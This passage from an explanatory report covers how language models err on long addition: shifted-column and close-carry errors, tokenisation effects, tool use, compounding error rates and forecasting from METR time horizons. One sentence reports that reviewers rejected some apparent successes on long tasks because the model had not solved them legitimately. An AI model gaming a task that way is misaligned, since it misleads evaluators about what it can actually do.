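When the models also had to answer in the same format, two worked examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%, but a description of the format made almost no difference. This may be why the choice of separator had so little effect on GPT-3.5, which was always given examples first.

### Shifted numbers and close carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested six models on much longer sums with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers, for 10,000 sums per model. All six models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The prompt limits what a model writes in its reply, but some of these models can reason in hidden text first.

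Bie and colleagues then looked for two kinds of error. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about once in 50,000 tries.

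A close carry error occurs in the digit to the left of a column that totals 9 or 10, including any carry it receives. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, so a model that misses the carry writes 2 as the first digit. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units add up to 9, so a model that carries when it shouldn't writes 3. Bie and colleagues checked only the first wrong digit from the left for this error, because later mistakes may follow from it. A random wrong digit would be counted as a close carry error about one time in 50. The one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues proposed would cause errors of this kind.

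| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit either pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to three | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to three | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | One | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. The two are easy to tell apart because a close carry error usually leaves most of the answer correct and a misalignment makes nearly all of it wrong. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% too long and sometimes had thousands of digits.

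### Why GPT-5 did better at every third length

GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser cuts numbers from the left into three-digit chunks, so a 12-digit number becomes four full chunks, while a 13-digit number has a single digit left over at the end. Bie and colleagues conclude that these short chunks make mistakes more likely. The likely reason is that the chunks match the usual comma grouping only when the number's length is a multiple of three.

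The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also read chunks of three digits, rose and fell in the same repeating pattern. When these two models shifted a number, they most often shifted it by three places, or one chunk. The models that read single digits showed no such pattern and usually shifted numbers by one place.

Three-digit chunks aren't necessarily worse, though. Models with digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help a model keep columns aligned, as long as the chunks are all the same size.

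### How small slips add up

A model that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can still get many long sums wrong. Bie and colleagues suggest that the model has the same small chance p of a mistake at every close carry, whatever happened at the earlier ones. If a sum has n close carries, the model gets all of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

We can find n by counting pairs of digits. A column that receives no carry is a close carry when its digits add up to 9 or 10, which is true of 10 + 9 = 19 of the 100 possible pairs. One that receives a carry is a close carry when its digits add up to 8 or 9, which is true of 9 + 10 = 19 pairs. So about 19% of the columns in a random sum are close carries, and a 50-digit sum has about 9.5 of them. If the model gets 1% of them wrong, it gets 0.99^9.5, or about 91%, of 50-digit sums right. A 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries, so accuracy falls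 to about 83%.

Bie and colleagues tested the idea on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate, then compared the predicted and actual positions of the first mistake. The predictions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made mistakes less often than predicted at the last close carry, near the units.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the model of independent errors. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning switched on, and the formula (1 − r)ⁿ fitted the results badly. They propose that small errors in attention build up along the input, and that the transformer writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. If the errors can point in two directions, their formula for accuracy reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),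 where c is the number of digits and r measures the noise. The table compares the two error models, with r = 1/6,000 so that they agree at 50 digits.

| Digits | Independent slips, 1% each | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 83% | 45% |
| 200 | 68% | 14% |

If errors build up, a model can look perfect on short sums and then fail quickly on longer ones. Testing at several lengths, rather than just one, can distinguish the two explanations.

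The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Bie and colleagues fitted their model only to sums that were correct or had a close carry error, whereas Raju and Netrapalli counted every mistake, including misalignments.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of their eight tasks, but it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically across lengths. When the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and follow one fixed method, its accuracy fitted the formula. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without that prompt, the model used different methods at different lengths.

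They also improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's multiplication with a prompt that made it label each digit with its place. They asked the model to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 347 becomes 3x² + 4x + 7, multiply the polynomials, and convert the result back. With this prompt, Flash did better than the larger Pro model with the ordinary question. The labels do the same job as the place markers that helped T5 in 2021, but require no retraining.

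### What current models can do

Newer models can add much longer numbers when they have room to reason. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, 20 at each length. The models could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including their reasoning. The table shows how many problems each of five models got right. The frontier models were tested on 31 October 2026.

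| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products of 2 to 20 digits (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 |

With written reasoning, the best models reliably add numbers of up to 100 digits but occasionally make mistakes with several hundred digits. Even sixty correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. GPT-6.1 Sol probably scored better at 1,000 digits than at 300 by luck.

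A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 close carries. A model that got 1% of them wrong would get about 15% of these sums right. To get 95% right, as GPT-6.1 Sol did, a model could get only about one in 3,700 close carries wrong, assuming it made no other kind of error. We can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol made other kinds, because Mohsenvand didn't sort the errors by type. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

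Some models failed mostly because they ran out of tokens, which happened on 17 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 18 failed 1,000-digit sums and 8 of Gemini 4 Argon's 11. A budget of 32,768 tokens allows about 33 tokens per column, including any copying and checking. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always finished well within the budget, so when their answers were wrong, nothing in their replies showed it.

The evidence on answers without written reasoning is older and less encouraging. In the survey by Ni, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning got 92.5% of a broad set of number tasks right at familiar lengths and 63.4% at longer ones. A high reasoning setting raised accuracy at the longer lengths to 85.0% but lowered it at the familiar ones to 86.4%, and used 21 times as many tokens. Reasoning helped much more with calculation than with reading numbers, such as comparing two values. Redwood Research's *Estimating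 No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, rather than to models doing more in a single pass.

### Why tools leave some errors

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool for running code. It usually wrote a short Python script and was far more accurate than any model without the tool. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result incorrectly.

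A model may also skip the tool because a calculation is small, as *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out, and then get it wrong. It may also miscopy numbers into the program. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), some models reliably copied 100 high-precision numbers into Python code, but none copied 300 or 500 without a mistake. The program would then do an exact calculation on the wrong inputs.

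Sketchpad, Mohsenvand's system, has the model do the arithmetic and ordinary code do the rest. The code shows a model with 0.8 billion weights a picture of three cells, such as two digits and a carry. The model outputs the result of that step, and the code writes it down and moves to the next cells. There are only 2,446 possible combinations of cells and operations, and Mohsenvand checked all of them, so if the code works as intended, the system gives exact answers to problems of any length. It solved all 220 test problems. The original model solved 23 without reasoning, though it also needed extra training before it could do the individual steps.

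### Errors that stay the same in every format

If an error comes from the format, changing the format should change the error. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a case where it didn't. Models had to count items and give the total as a numeral, in words or as spaced digits. Changing the format didn't consistently raise or lower the length at which they began to fail. Many of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were exactly 100 too low, such as 197 instead of 297. Such errors made up 32 of 47 errors with numerals, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. The last digit stayed right, so the model seems to have lost track of the hundreds while counting.

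Ni reports that when the answer to a subtraction problem should be negative, models often give the right digits but leave out the minus sign. Grouping the digits differently in the input is unlikely to fix this, because the digits are already correct.

Running out of tokens can also look like an arithmetic failure. Altabaa and colleagues tested GPT-5 on binary addition in four input formats. With medium reasoning, it ran out of tokens on between 3% and 25% of the problems, depending on the format. The cut-off answers counted as wrong and were most common on sums of intermediate length, so accuracy sometimes rose again on longer sums. From the scores alone, a reader might conclude that the format had affected the model's arithmetic.

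Replacing digits with unfamiliar symbols is a poor test of whether a model knows how to add. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) argues that a model that follows the rule should do equally well after any consistent swap of symbols. But when Reddy and colleagues wrote the numbers in other scripts, such as Thai or Tamil, average accuracy fell by about 66% to 87%. The models could do much of the arithmetic but had trouble reading the digits, and the prompt that helped most gave them a table matching the new digits to the ordinary ones.

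### A sequence of tests

The following tests start with the easiest change. Every version should use the same sums, and 20 sums are too few, because the difference between 17 and 19 correct answers can easily be due to chance.

1. Respace the numbers. Try plain digits, commas in groups of three, and spaces between all digits, with a few worked examples in each format. If commas help a model that reads multi-digit tokens, the chunks were probably the problem. Commas are unlikely to help a model that reads single digits, but labels that mark each digit's place may help it keep the columns aligned.
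2. Reorder the digits. Give the numbers units first and ask for the answer units first. If accuracy rises, the model was probably having trouble predicting carries before it reached them. A program should do the reversing, since Raju and Netrapalli found that models also make mistakes when reversing long lists. A lack of improvement proves little, because the model may simply be unused to reversed numbers.
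3. Allow written working. A large improvement suggests that the model lacked room to calculate. Count the answers that ran out of tokens separately, and raise the limit if there are many.
4. Allow a calculator or code. Record whether the model used the tool, which numbers it entered and what it copied back. If the entered numbers are wrong, the model misread or miscopied the question, and better arithmetic won't help.
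5. Compare the error patterns. Sort the wrong answers from each version into misalignments, close carries, runaway answers and the rest, and plot accuracy against length. Accuracy that peaks at every third length points to three-digit chunks. Misalignments that disappear after respacing point to the spacing, and close carries that disappear with reversed digits or written working point to the order of writing or the lack of room to calculate. The number of carries is a less useful guide, since Dalton found that Olmo 3's accuracy didn't fall steadily as carry chains got longer. If the same mistakes appear in every format, the cause is probably something else.

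## Forecasting reliable reasoning

Once we know why a current model fails, we may want to predict whether later models will fail the same way. Forecasters can make two opposite mistakes.

One forecasting mistake is to treat a failure caused by one input format as a limit on all transformers. In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues doubted that transformers could learn an addition rule that works for numbers of any length. Within three years, new position signals had let small models add numbers five times as long as those in training, so a forecast based on the 2021 result would have been too pessimistic.

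The other mistake is to treat success on hard problems as proof of reliability on easy ones. This inference usually works for people, who learn arithmetic before advanced mathematics, but Bie and colleagues point out that it fails for language models. In 2025, models won medals at international mathematics competitions but still made mistakes in long addition.

### Five steps

Before starting, a forecaster should write down exactly which task the model must do, which tools it may use, how often it must succeed, and by what date. The next steps are to explain the failure and then predict how long it will last.

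1. Find the part that fails. Checking an invoice, for example, involves reading the numbers, choosing the calculation, doing it and copying the result. These parts can improve at different speeds.
2. Try the cheap fixes. Change the format, let the model write out its working, and allow a calculator or code. If one of these removes the failure and real users can do the same, the failure should hardly affect the forecast. If the use rules the fix out, for instance because the model has to answer immediately, the failure still counts.
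3. Measure success at the rate the use requires. It takes about 300 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model is right at least 99% of the time, and about 3,000 for 99.9%.
4. Test reworded and longer cases. A score that drops sharply when only the wording changes is a poor starting point for a trend.
5. Extrapolate. Use the trend for the failing part, at the success rate the question specifies.

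### Small errors over long tasks

The third step matters because small error rates compound, as they do when carrying digits through a long sum. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
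|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

This calculation assumes that every step fails independently and that mistakes go uncorrected. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, its effective accuracy is 99.9% per step, and its success rate on 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. But a model that misreads the question will fail no matter how carefully it carries out the steps.

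### Time horizons at different success rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the best-known measure of how long a task they can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. But a 50% success rate is far too low for many uses, so a forecaster needs to convert the horizon to one for a higher success rate.

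METR also publishes horizons at 80% success. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there is no 99% figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

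We can still make a rough estimate for GPT-5 in two ways. We can assume a constant risk of a mistake per minute of work, similar to the step calculation above. Or we can draw the type of curve METR uses through the two published figures and extend it.

| Success rate | Task length with a constant risk of slips | Task length on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
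| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

The constant-risk estimate at 80% is too high, so random slips don't explain all of GPT-5's failures. It also seems to fail consistently on some tasks. In METR's breakdown of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts and checking could help with the mixed group, but not with the tasks it always fails. A user who knows which tasks it always completes can already rely on it for those, so the procedure starts by finding the part that fails.

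METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* infers that the 50% horizon stays a roughly constant multiple of the 80% horizon. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, and data from everyday work inside AI companies fit METR's expectation less well.

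OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table. The last two rows are rough estimates from drawing the type of curve METR uses through those rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
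|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length completed 50% of the time | About 50 minutes | About 130 minutes |
| Length completed 80% of the time | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By these estimates, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changed. The evidence is thin because the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, the figures understate the progress.

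*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the internal data. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work at 80% success. Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. If the best public models have a 50% horizon of 27 hours and GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons still holds, their 80% horizon is about five hours, or 25 times the internal figure. Some of the tasks that researchers assign may also be impossible. If one in ten is, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

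Even with these corrections, a large gap remains between benchmark tasks and everyday work. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to run and serve models.

The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its updated test set, and estimated the others. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasters can trust the growth rate more than the current horizons. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours,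 because the model had not solved the task legitimately.

### Rewording the question

Ni's survey describes several tests that make surface changes to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the leading models score above 95%. GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers in the problems, GSM-NoOp adds an irrelevant number, and GSM-Ranges uses much larger numbers. A person who understood the original problem would find the first two changes trivial. Models can be sensitive to all three, so Ni considers high GSM8K scores a poor guide to reliability.

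Ni also finds that success on isolated number tasks does not reliably predict success on numbers inside a passage. A model that compares 9.11 and 9.9 correctly when asked directly may still pick the wrong dose from a medical note. Forecasters should therefore test a model on the task in the form users will encounter.

A bad prompt can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, models handled the regional number formats tested by Reddy and colleagues much better after seeing two worked examples. Bie and colleagues tried several other wordings of their addition question, but none helped significantly. Wording and number format can be varied separately, and neither result could have been predicted from the other.

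The spread in a model's scores across input formats helps forecast its reliability. Suppose a model scores 98% in the best of five formats and 80% in the worst. The 98% is better evidence of what the model can do, but users who write their own prompts may get accuracy as low as 80%. If the spread shrinks from one model to the next, format is becoming less of a problem. If all five scores stay at 80%, the errors probably have a cause other than format.

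### How earlier forecasts have fared

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
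|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

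Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalls reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached just over two. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario of rapid AI takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, first put actual progress at about 65% of its pace and later revised this to about 75%.

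A forecast can also look wrong before its date and turn out to be nearly right. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the prediction much too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the prediction, although METR had by then added harder tasks. The March estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

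Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Near 100%, the same idea applies to failures. Going from 98% to 99% halves them, just as going from 80% to 90% does, so a score that seems to have stalled may still be improving quickly.

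This record isn't a reason to expect faster progress on everything, because most of the questions had answers that a computer could check, and developers can train models on such tasks directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

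### Will format failures last?

Bie and colleagues accept that tools or extra training could probably fix addition errors, but they worry about the weaknesses that nobody has found yet. They argue that correcting weaknesses one at a time, as people discover them, is not a viable path to reliable general-purpose systems. If they are right, we can expect each fix to stay narrow and new simple failures to keep appearing in tasks that developers haven't trained models for.

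Some evidence fits this prediction. By late 2025, leading models could count the letters in "strawberry" but not in slight variations of it. *Shattered Compositionality* found that partly learned skills interfere with each other, and that neither larger models nor scratchpads removed the problem. The prediction would be wrong if researchers kept inventing simple tasks in unfamiliar formats and each new generation of models failed fewer of them at the first attempt. Li and Sproat's invented number systems, which Claude Opus 4.8 solved after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done poorly, are a test of this kind. One such result is not enough to refute the argument, but ten would be strong evidence against it.

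The opposing view is that tools, training and writing out intermediate steps will make format failures short-lived. Todd's forecasts assumed that results would keep improving through reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success), extra computation while answering, and software that lets models work as agents. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for nearly every arithmetic problem where format causes errors. Ni adds that rewarding each correct intermediate step makes arithmetic considerably more reliable than rewarding only the final answer, without changing the model's design.

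On this view, a checkable format failure should disappear within one or two model generations, and the 80% horizon should grow as fast as the 50% horizon. Evidence against this view would include a widening gap between the two horizons, or a simple, checkable failure that lasted several generations even with tools and written working allowed. There is some sign of such a gap in the OpenAI figures, but it could instead reflect changes in the work that researchers assigned.

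The two views differ mainly over how much fixing one failure helps with the next. Ni's review also suggests that some format failures will last longer than others. Changes to tokenisers and position signals often work only in models trained from scratch, so developers mostly improve existing models by training them further and having them write out their steps. A model may therefore keep failing when it answers immediately, long after it can solve the same problem with written steps.

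### A worked forecast

One possible forecasting question is whether a public language model will, by 31 December 2027, get at least 99% of random 1,000-digit sums right using written reasoning but no code.

We first find which part fails. In Mohsenvand's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 such sums right and never ran out of tokens, so its one error was a mistake in reading, adding or copying digits.

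Code would remove nearly all of the difficulty, and if the question allowed code, the answer would almost certainly be yes. Without it, we can still try simple fixes such as commas, place labels, and having the model add the numbers again and compare the answers. This second pass could help a great deal, because two attempts with unrelated slips would rarely agree on the same wrong answer.

The third step is to measure success at 99%. Nineteen correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 75% to almost 100%, so we need several hundred more sums. The 95% score at 1,000 digits was probably slightly lucky, since the model scored lower at 300. The fourth step is to include sums with long carry chains, numbers inside a paragraph, and other lengths.

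Until we have those results, we can extrapolate from two starting points, 95% and 85% accuracy on 1,000-digit sums. To get from 95% to 99%, a model must cut its error rate by a factor of five, from about one in 20,000 columns to about one in 100,000. From 85%, it must cut the rate by a factor of 16. If the risk per column is constant, halving it doubles the length a model can handle, so we can use METR's doubling times. The table uses the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the long-run figure of about seven months (Greenblatt gives 210 days), counting from the end of October 2026.

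| Success rate today | Date of 99% at the recent pace | Date of 99% at the long-run pace |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| 85% | January 2028 | March 2029 |

Only one of the four dates falls before the deadline, though a second misses it by about two weeks. METR's pace comes from software tasks and may not apply to addition, and developers have little reason to improve long addition without code. But several companies will release new models before the deadline, and only one has to succeed. A second pass may already be enough, and forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of progress on checkable tasks. A forecaster could reasonably put the chance at about 65%.

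The tests in the earlier steps could change this estimate a lot. If GPT-6.1 Sol got 297 of 300 sums right with a second pass, the estimate would rise above 90%. If it kept making the same mistakes in every format, even when it checked its work, about 35% would be more reasonable.
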